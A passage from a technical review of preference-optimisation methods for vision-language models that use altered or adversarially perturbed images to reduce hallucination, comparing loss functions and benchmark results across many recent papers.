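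Removing the image completely can also produce rejected answers that are correct. Zhang, Tang and colleagues obtain rejected answers by masking the image, so that the model has to answer from its language prior. For example, a model asked the colour of a bear it can't see may guess "brown". That guess is a useful rejected answer if the original image shows a polar bear, but if it shows a brown bear, training would lower the probability of a correct answer.

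They deal with such mislabelled pairs by changing the loss. If m is the DPO margin, including the factor β, they replace −log σ(m) with

L = ( 1 − σ(m)^q ) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. For larger q, the weight of each update is the DPO weight multiplied by σ(m)^q. Suppose that a pair is mislabelled and the model continues to favour the answer marked as worse, so that σ(m) is 0.1. With q = 1, the pair then counts for a tenth of what it would under DPO. The drawback is that correctly labelled pairs that the model finds hard lose weight in the same way, and these may be the ones it most needs.

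LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on existing preference data plus answers from masked images, scored 36.4 on the final test of VLind-Bench with the new loss, compared with 29.9 with plain DPO. But the new loss lowered its score on the benchmark's test of commonsense bias from 44.7 to 40.4, and hardly changed the share of descriptions with invented objects on Object HalBench.

Another option is to filter the pairs. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 5,733 pairs from a model's own answers to questions that already had good and bad human-written answers. It used the human answers only to check the pairs. Qwen3-Max, a separate language model, scored both answers in each pair against the human ones. This check classed 510 pairs (9%) as invalid because the chosen answer resembled the bad human answer or scored lower than the rejected one. Pairs with tied scores could pass, so the share with no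 real difference in quality may be larger.

Before training, Zhang, Li and colleagues apply a filter that uses no labels. It removes answers to which the model assigns a low probability as text, and pairs in which the two answers have unusually different probabilities. The filter removed 287 pairs, 236 of which were among the 510 invalid ones. It was therefore quite precise, but it missed more than half of the invalid pairs, and about 5% of the final training set was still invalid by this standard.

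### From noisy images to self-made pairs

Researchers have used noisy images to produce rejected answers since at least POVID, a method described in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024). POVID used 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data, with the existing correct answers as the chosen ones, so only the rejected answers had to be made. In the first stage, GPT-4V inserted plausible errors into the correct answers. In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues also added noise to the image during training and used the model's own errors.

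They built the rejected answer token by token. At each position, the model received the noisy image and the correct answer up to that point, and its most probable next token became the rejected token. The rejected answer therefore stays close to the correct one, differing only where the model predicts a different token. In one example, the picture shows a knife and a plate, and the model is continuing a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. With moderate noise, it ranks "fork" above "plate", presumably because forks often accompany knives in its training data. With more noise, the most probable word is "pixel". The noise level determines whether a wrong answer reflects the language prior or just describes the noise.

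POVID's loss evaluates the chosen answer on the original image and the noise-induced answer on the noisy one, so it compares answers across two images. The loss also includes the GPT-4V answer, evaluated on the original image, as a second rejected answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two sources of errors separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before training, 66.8% of its captions contained an invented object. Training with noisy images alone reduced this to 50.4%, GPT-4V's deliberate errors alone reduced it to 39.6%, and both together reduced it to 31.8%. With noisy images alone, the POPE score fell slightly, from 85.90 to 85.19.

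SeVa used neither GPT-4V nor the ground truth. Zhu and colleagues took questions from two datasets about text in images, TextVQA and OCR-VQA, and used LLaVA-1.5 to write both answers. They then trained on these pairs of answers, evaluating both on the original image. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 0.7 hours on eight GPUs.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved most on tests graded by GPT-4. Its score rose from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, which requires open-ended answers, and from 63.4 to 72.2 on LLaVA-Bench. Scores changed much less on tests with fixed answers. They rose from 85.9 to 86.7 on POPE and from 64.3 to 65.6 on the multiple-choice test MMBench, but fell from 62.0 to 60.7 on GQA, which has compositional questions about photographs. The 13-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, except that its GQA score stayed level.

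This difference calls for caution because Zhu and colleagues found that the trained models wrote longer answers on both tests graded by GPT-4. They regard the extra detail as an improvement, and it may well be one for users. But GPT-4 could score detailed answers higher even if the model reads the image no better, and the gains were small on the tests where length can't help. On POPE, ordinary fine-tuning on 102,000 labelled examples from the same two datasets matched SeVa's 86.7, although SeVa needed far less data and no labels.

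Zhu and colleagues also compared alterations by training the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs made with each one. Each row shows the resulting MM-Vet score for one alteration.

| Alteration | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.5 |
| Random flip | 33.7 |
| Random crop, resized | 33.8 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 |
| Automatically chosen mix (AutoAug) | 35.0 |
| Mix used in the MoCo method | 37.0 |
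| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 |

Medium-strength alterations worked best, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most useful rejected answers are wrong but plausible. POVID's "pixel" example fits this, because a model learns little from rejecting an answer it would never give on a clean image. It is less clear why flipping the image produced almost half the gain of the best noise, since a flipped photograph still contains every object. Zhu and colleagues suggest that flipped text is harder to read, which is plausible for book covers and shop signs. It is also possible that part of the gain doesn't depend on lost visual information.

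### How much the altered image contributes

Huang and colleagues ran the control that SeVa lacked. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on questions from HiTab, GQA or VQA v2, which contains open-ended questions about photographs. Like SeVa, VisualDeltas uses response pairs, and the shrunken image never appears in training.

When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HiTab, the unlabelled variant raised its accuracy there from 67.93% to 71.91%, and the labelled variant raised it to 71.40%. On WikiTQ, a set of questions about other tables, the labelled variant raised accuracy from 66.40% to 69.90%, and the unlabelled variant raised it to 67.15%. The labelled variant used only about 2,800 pairs, while the unlabelled variant used all 7,417. Checking the answers helped most when the model trained on GQA. There, the labelled variant raised GQA accuracy from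 39.95% to 47.50%, and the unlabelled variant raised it to 43.35%.

For the control, Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question using the full-size image and paired a right answer with a wrong one, so these pairs have the same contrast between right and wrong but involve no altered image. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points, summed over the test sets.

| Trained on | Model size | Wrong answer from the shrunken image | Wrong answer from the full-size image |
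|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 7B | 10.23 | 10.21 |
| VQA v2 | 7B | 10.39 | 8.34 |
| GQA | 7B | 12.84 | 9.12 |
| HiTab | 3B | 10.10 | 9.42 |
| VQA v2 | 3B | 9.85 | 8.50 |
| GQA | 3B | 10.95 | 8.91 |

The shrunken image helped in every row, which is decent evidence that it adds something, but the control achieved 71% to nearly 100% of the gain without it. Most of the labelled variant's benefit therefore comes from contrasting right answers with wrong ones. The altered image is still a convenient source of wrong answers, particularly for questions a model nearly always gets right on the original.

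The strength of the alteration also matters, at least for the larger model. When Huang and colleagues trained this model on HiTab without labels and shrank the images only to 80%, its HiTab accuracy ended at 66.79%, slightly below where it started, as one would expect if the ranking of the answers was close to arbitrary. Gaussian noise and motion blur worked about as well as strong shrinking, both reaching 72.22% on HiTab.

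The smaller model behaved differently. After unlabelled training on VQA v2, its accuracy on WikiTQ rose from 38.45% to 52.20% with images shrunk to a tenth, and to 52.00% with images shrunk to 80%. Images shrunk to 80% lose little visual quality, so better use of visual detail cannot easily explain a gain of more than 13 points. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with no rejected answers, had already raised accuracy to 48.30%, so training may simply have made the model's answers more orderly.

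Training could change the length of a model's answers without making it use the image more. Huang and colleagues found that answers on shrunken images were consistently longer, especially when wrong, as the model reasoned at length about tables it couldn't read. Choosing the shorter answer would therefore identify the preferred one in many pairs, and answers did become shorter after training. Huang and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning. The model could also have learned a text-only rule favoring short answers, which response pairs allow, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

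One result does suggest a link to vision. On MathVision, a set of math problems with simple diagrams, shrinking the images barely affects accuracy, and VisualDeltas barely improved it. Gains were larger on the table and photograph questions, where resolution matters. A general improvement in reasoning or style should have helped on MathVision too, unless those problems are too hard for the model, which solved only about a quarter of them.

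Huang and colleagues also tested the trained models on images shrunk to a tenth. After labelled training on HiTab, the larger model's accuracy on these images rose from 40.00% to 50.95% on WikiTQ and from 33.46% to 37.44% on HiTab. The WikiTQ gain is about three times the gain on full-size images, even though the model never trained on shrunken ones. Part of the reason may be that the model rambles less when it can't read the table. Response pairs don't directly train the model to answer better on degraded images, so any such gain has to carry over from training on the originals.

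### Training on the noisy image itself

P²-DPO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trains on degraded images, using a different kind of preference pair for each of two failures. In the first, a model attends to the right part of an image but still gives a wrong answer. In the second, its answer changes under slight noise, which in some of the paper's examples is invisible to people.

For the first failure, they use the model's attention to find the region most relevant to the question. The model generates the chosen answer from the original image plus an enlarged crop of that region, and the rejected answer from the image with the region partly erased. DPO compares both answers on the original image, so this is a response pair. The crop gives the model a better view for the chosen answer, whereas SeVa uses the answer the model would have given anyway.

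For the second failure, the rejected answer comes from an image with Gaussian noise. The chosen answer comes from the original, with a further step that boosts the tokens the noise makes less likely. At each position, the model's scores are combined as

score = 1.1 × (score on the original) − 0.1 × (score on the noisy image)

with the choice limited to tokens that are plausible on the original. Suppose that "fork" scores 3.0 on the original and 1.0 on the noisy image, while "knife" scores 2.5 and 3.0. The combined scores are 3.2 and 2.45, so the lead of "fork" grows from 0.5 to 0.75. DPO then compares the two answers on the noisy image, which makes this a stability pair. It is sound as long as the noise leaves the relevant object recognisable.

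Zhang, Li and colleagues add a "calibration loss" to the first kind of pair. With I₊ for the image plus its crop and I₋ for the image with the region erased, it is

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c | I₊) / π(y_c | I₋) ] − β log[ π_ref(y_r | I₊) / π_ref(y_r | I₋) ] )

The second term contains only the frozen reference model, although it looks like the usual term for the rejected answer. Training can't change it, so it affects only how much weight the example receives. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer y_c on I₊ and lowers it on I₋. This is in effect an image pair, so the erasure must have removed the evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the erasure as mild. If the fork is still visible through it, the calibration loss lowers the probability of a correct answer.

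They have another reason for using the model's own answers. They argue that DPO can't learn from a chosen answer that the reference model would almost never write, because the log-ratio becomes infinite and the weight of the update drops to zero. This isn't true at the start of training, when the log-ratio is zero for every answer, however improbable. Such answers may still be harder to learn from in practice. When Huang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones for their 7-billion-parameter model, HiTab accuracy ended at 67.55%, a little below the starting point. On WikiTQ, however, the same training reached 70.55%, better than either variant of VisualDeltas.

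On LLaVA-1.5-7B, P²-DPO did better than DPO on human preference labels for the same questions:

| Test | Before training | DPO with human labels | P²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (average F1, higher is better) | 85.10 | 86.38 | 87.44 |
| MMHal-Bench (score from 0 to 6, higher is better) | 1.97 | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| AMBER (% of responses with hallucinations, lower is better) | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved, from 86.90 to 88.21 on POPE and from 29.0% to 24.9% on AMBER, where lower is better. The 3-billion-parameter version gained less, and its AMBER score fell only from 39.1% to 38.2%.

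Neither kind of pair produces much of this gain by itself. Without the stability pairs, LLaVA's POPE score was 85.27, almost the same as before training. Without the response pairs it was 85.84, and without the calibration loss it was 86.17. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the parts complement each other, though it isn't obvious why performance on yes/no questions about clean photographs depends so heavily on training with noisy ones. Small differences on AMBER deserve little weight, because the full method's hallucination rate is 26.7% in the main comparison but 29.27% in the test of its parts.

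Zhang, Li and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the POPE images. At a standard deviation of 0.20, P²-DPO was more than 4 F1 points ahead of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. It was already 2.3 points ahead on clean images, so only about half of the lead comes from better resistance to noise. All the models they compared got worse under heavy noise. The test uses the same type of noise as the training, and this is the easiest kind of robustness to achieve. Coping with random noise is also poor evidence that a model can resist optimised perturbations.

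## Preferring the original image over an altered one for the same answer

With response pairs, such as those of SeVa and VisualDeltas, a model can learn to distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one using the text alone. Image pairs prevent this because the answer stays the same and only the image changes.

### The image-pair loss

With s(y, V) again standing for the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, the loss for a chosen answer y_c, an original image V and an altered image V′ is

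L = −log σ( β [ s(y_c, V) − s(y_c, V′) ] )

Changing an answer's probability by the same factor for both images doesn't lower the loss. If training cuts the probability of "a plate and a fork" to a third of its earlier value whichever image is shown, both log-ratios fall by 1.10, so their difference stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.69.

Now suppose training raises the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.85 on the original image and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 on the altered image. The log-ratios are 0.06 and −1.10, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.64. Nearly all of this drop comes from the altered image. An answer that starts at 0.80 can become at most 1.25 times as probable, while its probability on V′ can keep falling. At least for short answers, an image pair mostly teaches a model what not to answer on V′. This is sound only if the alteration removed the evidence for the answer.

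### From crops to generated pictures

Wang and colleagues proposed this loss in 2024 to fix the "unconditional preference" they had found. Their method, mDPO, adds the loss to ordinary DPO and uses a random crop of less than 20% of the original image as the rejected image. A third term, the anchor −log σ( β s(y_c, V) ), penalises the model when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model.

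Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with and without each addition:

| Training | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | Object HalBench (% of responses with invented objects) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor. The largest gain on MMHal-Bench was on questions that assume something false about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 under DPO to 4.17. There are only a dozen of these questions, and although they are labeled "adversarial", their images have not been altered. But on AMBER, mDPO's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in the images than DPO's did (67.4% compared with 74.1%).

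*V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) edits the content of images instead of cropping them. A vision-language model describes a photograph and locates its objects, ChatGPT proposes an unlikely replacement for one of them, and a diffusion model paints it in. In the paper's example, the edited picture shows a couple using a kitchen knife to cut a pile of rocks instead of a cake. The answer is "a pile of rocks", so the edited picture seems to be the chosen image and the original the rejected one, the reverse of mDPO's order.

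V-DPO also rewards the model for answering differently with the image than without it. When two images are paired with the same answer, the answer's text-only probability is the same for both and cancels out. This leaves the usual margin, but with the trained model's log-probabilities multiplied by a factor below 1, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.75 for their synthetic data. The model then has to separate the two images further to reach the same loss.

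The V-DPO study trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic pairs, some contrasting two answers and others two images. The model's POPE score rose from 85.98 to 86.42 with plain DPO and to 86.92 with V-DPO. The study also used HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers that rest on memorised knowledge. On its strict measure, which credits a question only if the model answers it correctly for every image paired with it, accuracy rose from 13.19% to 21.97% with DPO and 22.20% with V-DPO. Nearly all of that gain therefore came from the data rather than the new loss.

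*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Image-DPO. Given an existing photograph, the model proposes an edit or a new picture, picks an image tool to make it, and writes questions and answers about the result. Luo and colleagues then blur, pixelate or edit the content of each picture, and train on pairs of the intact and altered versions.

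They also built a benchmark, ViLP, with 300 questions and three images for each. Each question states a fact that suggests an answer, for example that soccer balls are spheres, and then asks about the picture. One image matches the suggested answer and the other two contradict it, for instance by showing a ring-shaped ball. On the 600 contradicting images, people scored 98.33%, while GPT-4o scored 66.17% with the images and zero without them.

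For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Luo and colleagues compared Image-DPO with response pairs from the same pipeline. The table gives accuracy on the contradicting images.

| Training | With the suggestive fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.67% | 37.67% |
| Response pairs on intact images | 31.34% | 37.83% |
| Response pairs on damaged images | 31% | 37.5% |
| Image-DPO | 34.17% | 39.33% |

The control in the third row shows that exposure to damaged pictures doesn't explain the gain. But the differences are small, and in the first column Image-DPO leads either kind of response pair by fewer than 20 questions out of 600.

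Another model, Cambrian-8B, improved far more, from 8.67% to 20.83%, but this result is hard to interpret because some of the gain may just come from following the answer format better. Before training, the model failed to answer in one word, as instructed, in 62% of cases. When Luo and colleagues checked those longer answers by hand and credited the correct ones, its accuracy was 47.92%.

### The term that does not cancel

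In the derivation of DPO, the reward for an answer is β s(y, V) + β log Z(V). For an image pair, the difference between the two rewards is

r(V, y_c) − r(V′, y_c) = u + c

with u = β [ s(y_c, V) − s(y_c, V′) ] and c = β log Z(V) − β log Z(V′).

The Bradley–Terry model would therefore give the loss −log σ(u + c), but mDPO's image term minimises −log σ(u). V-DPO and Image-DPO also drop c, and cross-image losses such as AdPO's have the same leftover term. Z(V) is large when the reference model tends to answer well on V, so there is no reason to expect it to be equal for a clear photograph and a blurred one.

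Liu and colleagues, who proposed the symmetric method SymMPO, show from the gradients that leaving out c changes only the weight of each update, because c doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. The weight should be proportional to σ(−(u + c)) but is proportional to σ(−u). At the start of training u is zero, so every image pair gets a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be 0.12 for c = 2 and 0.88 for c = −2.

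*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the leftover term as an offset that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each example. This is correct in theory, but both weights are positive, so dropping c never reverses the direction of an update. It does give the pairs the wrong relative weights, and the loss is no longer the likelihood it is presented as.

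A more fundamental problem than the missing constant is that a preference between images is partly about the images themselves, and no change to the model's answers can express that part. For example, adding a fixed bonus to the reward of every answer on V changes how often a judge prefers V to V′ with the same answer, but it leaves the best model unchanged because a model determines only its answer, not its image.

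Luo and colleagues have a different defence of the loss. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

−log σ(u + c) ≤ ½ [ −log σ(2u) ] + ½ [ −log σ(2c) ]

The second term doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it and minimise the first, which is the image-pair loss with β doubled. (The paper's printed loss lacks the logarithms, but the derivation has them until the last step.) Image-DPO therefore minimises an upper bound on the correct loss, but the bound can be very loose. With u = 5 and c = −5, the correct loss is still 0.69, while the bound is about 5.0 and almost flat, so training has nearly stopped. The paper's formal statement also omits the second term, and without it the inequality fails for these values.

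### Comparing answers on the same input

SymMPO avoids the problem by never comparing rewards across images. Liu and colleagues pair each photograph V with the most similar one in the dataset, V′, as measured by CLIP, and obtain a correct answer for each, y and y′. The main part of the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ s(y, V) − s(y′, V) ] ) − log σ( β [ s(y′, V′) − s(y, V′) ] )

Each bracket contains a single image, so Z cancels exactly. The answer preferred for one image is also rejected for the other, a reversal that ordinary preference data lack. If V shows a fork and V′ a knife, a model that favours "fork" regardless of the picture gains on the first term and loses at least as much on the second.

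Rearranging the four log-ratios shows how close SymMPO is to the method it corrects. The two brackets add up to

[ s(y, V) − s(y, V′) ] + [ s(y′, V′) − s(y′, V) ]

which is the margin of an image pair for y plus that of an image pair for y′ with the images swapped. The leftover terms of those two pairs are c and −c. They would cancel in the sum, and they remain only because the loss applies σ to each pair separately. If a method already trains on image pairs in both directions, the correction may therefore change rather little.

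SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO, an anchor for each answer and a penalty that keeps the two margins similar. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 21,400 image-question combinations with each method:

| Test | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (accuracy over all questions) | 40.21% | 42.78% | 44.28% |
| MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| AMBER questions (accuracy) | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
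| Object HalBench (responses with invented objects) | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

SymMPO beat mDPO on all four tests, but on AMBER the gain from DPO to mDPO was more than four times the gain from mDPO to SymMPO. On Object HalBench, plain DPO was clearly the best. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of fine detail in the captions they used to build their answers. But plain DPO learned from answers built on the same kind of captions, so this doesn't explain why it did better. Removing the symmetric terms from SymMPO lowered its MMHal-Bench score to 2.53 but slightly improved its Object HalBench result, to 18.1%.

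Deng and colleagues solve the problem with in-context visual contrastive optimization (IC-VCO), which puts V and V′ into one input with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The method then compares y with y′. A second comparison uses the same two images but points the instruction to the other one, so the preferred answer changes. Z depends on the images and instruction together, so it is identical for the two answers and cancels. The order of the images is random, which prevents the model from relying on position.

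Users mostly show a model one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on single images with DPO. When the model ranks the answers correctly with both images, and more confidently than with one, an extra loss pulls its single-image ranking towards its two-image ranking.

Deng and colleagues trained each of two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision, on images generated by a text-to-image model and, separately, on edited photographs. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks.

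| Training | Interleave, generated | Interleave, edited | OneVision, generated | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

mDPO, which has the leftover term, and SymMPO, which doesn't, are never more than 0.18 points apart, and each is ahead in two columns. Deng and colleagues left out SymMPO's extra DPO term, so this is not the full method, but the result suggests that the leftover term does little practical harm.

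IC-VCO is ahead in every column, though perhaps for a reason other than Z canceling. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, about two thirds of its lead over the next-best method comes from one benchmark, BLINK, where many questions involve several images. Training with two images at a time could help on those questions whether or not Z cancels.

Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the harm directly. Training on image pairs scored lower than training on response pairs, by 1.97 points with the generated images and 0.56 points with the edited ones. But switching from response pairs to image pairs both introduces the leftover term and changes what the model compares, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

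### Choosing what to remove

The choice of rejected image has a larger and clearer effect. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated photograph, 40.7% of Bunny's responses on Object HalBench contained invented objects, about the same as the 40.3% without any image pairs. Crops of under 20% lowered this to 27.0%, and crops of 20% to 50% to 33.7%. A standard mix of mild alterations from the MoCo v2 method gave 32.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that random images are too easy to reject, while mild alterations may not make an image clearly worse.

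Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, choose the damage more carefully. They mask a random 9% of the image, repeat this 30 times, and keep the version whose CLIP features are least similar to those of the original. Since the masked area is always the same size, a low similarity suggests that the mask has covered something important. They compared this with cruder alterations on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

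| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench (higher is better) | AMBER invented-object score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No image pairs | 2.81 | 2.5 |
| 9% masked, selected with CLIP | 3.03 | 1.9 |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 2.4 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 2.1 |
| 30% masked in random blocks | 2.64 | 2.8 |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 2.6 |

Rotation and random blocks were worse than no image pairs on both tests, as would be expected if these alterations often leave the evidence in place. A rotated photograph of a fork still shows a fork, so the image pair trains the model to make a correct answer less likely. A black image removes all the evidence, which may be why it did better than the crop on MMHal-Bench even though it is trivial to recognise. Masking 9% of the image in the right place worked much better than masking 30% at random, so the location of the masking matters more than the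 amount.

PEA-DPO's loss makes a badly chosen altered image especially harmful. It has no reference model, so it is no longer a DPO likelihood, and it compares the answer's average log-probability per token on the two images. An image pair keeps affecting training until that average is 4.5 higher on the original, where a typical token must then be about 90 times as probable. If the altered image were a rotated photograph for which the answer was still correct, the loss would train the model to make that answer much less probable on the rotated image than on the original.

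Even with good images, the image pairs contributed less to the improvement than the response pairs. Response pairs alone raised LLaVA's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.81, and adding image pairs raised it to 3.02 in the main experiment. AMBER coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, so the trained model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images.

CLIP similarity to the original image is an imperfect guide for choosing the rejected image, because the most conspicuous part of a picture may have nothing to do with the answer. *AdaViP* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares candidate images with the answer instead. One model lists the objects in the photograph, others locate and outline them, and an inpainting model removes each object in turn. The rejected image is the version that CLIP rates as the worst match to the chosen answer. If the answer describes people playing with a frisbee, that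 will probably be the version without the frisbee.

Lu and colleagues found that their model learned to reject these altered images faster than it learned to reject wrong answers. AdaViP therefore compares the chosen answer on the original image with both the wrong answer and the chosen answer on the altered image, and gives more weight to whichever of these two alternatives still has the higher implicit reward, β s. If this reward is −0.2 for the wrong answer and −1.0 for the altered image, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. AdaViP reduced the share of responses with invented objects on Object HalBench by 93.7%, but this figure reflects the image pairs, the response pairs and the new weighting together.

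Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HII-DPO* that even when the right object has been removed, the altered image usually still shows most of the things the chosen answer mentions. Removing the fork makes only part of "a plate and a fork" wrong, but training on the image pair lowers the probability of the whole answer given the altered image, including the plate. They also argue that random crops destroy the scene that triggers the language prior. A model may mention an absent sink when describing a kitchen, but it is unlikely to do so when describing a close-up of a wall.

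HII-DPO searches for images that trigger the prior. A detector finds an object and the method masks it, repeating until the detector finds nothing. The model under training then describes the picture ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention the masked object, the picture goes into the training data.

Yang and colleagues then train on two continuations of one description of the altered picture, an accurate sentence and a sentence that mentions something absent. Both sentences belong to the same picture, so Z cancels, unlike with image pairs. The words before them are also identical, so the loss penalizes only the faulty sentence. HII-DPO cut hallucination rates by up to 92% compared with the models before this training. This result supports removing objects, but not the image-pair loss in particular.

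Removing key content therefore seems better than damaging the image at random. It is more likely to make the original answer wrong, as the loss requires, and it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so fewer other differences between the images can explain the preference.

### Recognising the damage instead of the content

Because both images have the same answer, the model cannot use text alone to tell the preferred example from the rejected one, but it can still use how the images look. If every rejected image is blurred or partly masked, the model can lower the loss by making its answers less probable whenever an image looks damaged, without checking whether the image contains the object in question, such as a fork.

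Deng and colleagues extend this objection to images that look clean. A text-to-image model that redraws a photograph from a caption also changes the lighting, style and background, because no caption specifies them all. A similar photograph from a database differs in as many ways. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest difference that separates their examples, and a change of style is simpler to detect than a missing fork.

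The pipeline edits one detail of each photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. A vision-language model takes a photograph, a right answer and a wrong answer, and plans an edit, usually one that makes the wrong answer true, such as turning a fork into a knife. An image editor makes the edit, and the vision-language model checks the result. The pipeline also rewrites the right answer to fit the new picture, changing as little as possible. This produced 19,453 examples. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 to their originals, compared with 72.88 for the generated images.

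Every method that Deng and colleagues tested scored higher with the edited images, by between 0.08 and 1.23 points. IC-VCO also ranked the edited pairs correctly less often during training, so they seem harder. But plain DPO, which never compares two images, improved too, by 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than removing a visual shortcut, perhaps from answers that differ in only one detail.

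Editing makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't remove it, because image editors leave traces. The symmetric comparisons in SymMPO and IC-VCO offer better protection. Each comparison holds the images fixed, so a model gains nothing by making every answer less probable on edited images. But if the edited image always goes with the stranger answer, as with the pile of rocks in V-DPO, the model could still learn to expect something strange whenever an image looks edited.

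The shortcut of recognising damage can't fully explain the gains from image pairs. ViLP's pictures are strange but undamaged, so a model that had only learned to recognise damage should answer questions about them as before, yet Image-DPO modestly improved results on them. A more direct test would damage a part of the picture irrelevant to the question and check whether the right answer becomes less probable. The experiments described here don't include such a test.

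### Corrupted and attacked images

The experiments on mDPO, V-DPO, Image-DPO, SymMPO, IC-VCO and PEA-DPO don't measure resistance to adversarial perturbations, and the main results for AdaViP and HII-DPO also concern hallucination. There is no strong reason to expect training on image pairs to help against adversarial attacks, because it rewards a model for changing its answer when the picture changes. This might even make the model more sensitive to small perturbations.

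The closest evidence is from R-Bench, one of the five benchmarks Deng and colleagues used, which tests models on ordinary corruptions and distortions. mDPO with generated images raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on distorted pictures from 55.96 to 60.40 but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 66.16 to 63.03. Of the methods they applied to LLaVA-OneVision, only IC-VCO with edited images raised its score, to 66.68.

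## Perturbations that push the model to answer from text alone

MBPO's perturbations make the correct answer less likely but don't ensure that the model falls back on its language prior. B-APO (bias-targeted adversarial preference optimization), by Zhao, Ding and colleagues, tries to cause that fallback directly. It perturbs the input until the model answers much as it would without the image, then trains the model to reject that answer for the original image. Both the preferred and rejected answers are paired with the original image, so these are response pairs, and a rule based only on the text can still tell the two answers apart.

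### The masked image as a target

B-APO first runs the frozen reference model on the question t with zeros in place of the image's vectors. This gives the distribution of answers that the attack aims for:

q_lang(y) = π_ref(y | masked image, t)

The attack then looks for a small change δ to the connector's output h that brings the model's answers close to this distribution:

minimise KL( π(· | h + δ, t) ‖ q_lang ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

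A single gradient step gives an approximate solution:

δ = −ε · sign( ∇ₕ KL( π(· | h, t) ‖ q_lang ) )

This is the fast gradient sign method with a minus sign, because the attack lowers a quantity instead of raising it.

Suppose the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.80, "knife" 0.10 and all other answers 0.10, and that masking the image changes these to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. If all other answers are counted as one, the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.55. A perturbation that moves the model to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 reduces the divergence from the masked distribution to 0.05. If "fork" fell to 0.45 but "knife" stayed at 0.10, with the difference going to answers such as "spoon", the divergence would still be 0.39. B-APO's objective therefore favours the particular mistake that the language prior suggests, unlike MBPO's.

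The target only approximates the language prior, since a row of zero vectors is unlike anything the model received in training. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make a text-only version of one of their tests by showing models a plain single-colour picture. The attempt failed, and some commercial models returned error messages. Answers to a masked image may partly reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the language prior.

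A mirrored attack changes the embeddings of the question's words and leaves the system prompt alone. It pushes the model towards the answers the reference model gives when it receives the image but zeros in place of the question. The goal is to get answers that describe the picture and ignore what the user asked. For example, when asked for the colour of the plate, the model might reply that there is a plate and a fork on a table.

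Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that 12.3% of the model's answers relied too heavily on the text when the inputs were unaltered. The image-side attack raised this to 58.2%, and masking the image raised it to 64.8%. After the attack, 42.1% of answers correctly combined image and question, compared with 2.3% after masking. The researchers consider this the attack's main advantage over masking. But B-APO trains on the answers and discards the perturbed inputs, so a more realistic input helps only if it leads to a more useful wrong answer.

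### Filtering the rejected answers

After the attack, the model samples an answer y from the perturbed input. B-APO keeps it as a rejected answer only if

log π_ref(y | masked image, t) > log π_ref(y | image, t) + 0.5

B-APO keeps an answer only if the reference model assigns it a probability at least e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as high without the image as with it. If "a plate and a knife" has a probability of 0.10 without the image and 0.04 with it, the logarithms differ by 0.92 and B-APO keeps the answer. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.04, the logarithms differ by only 0.22 and B-APO discards it. For the question-side attack, a matching filter masks the question.

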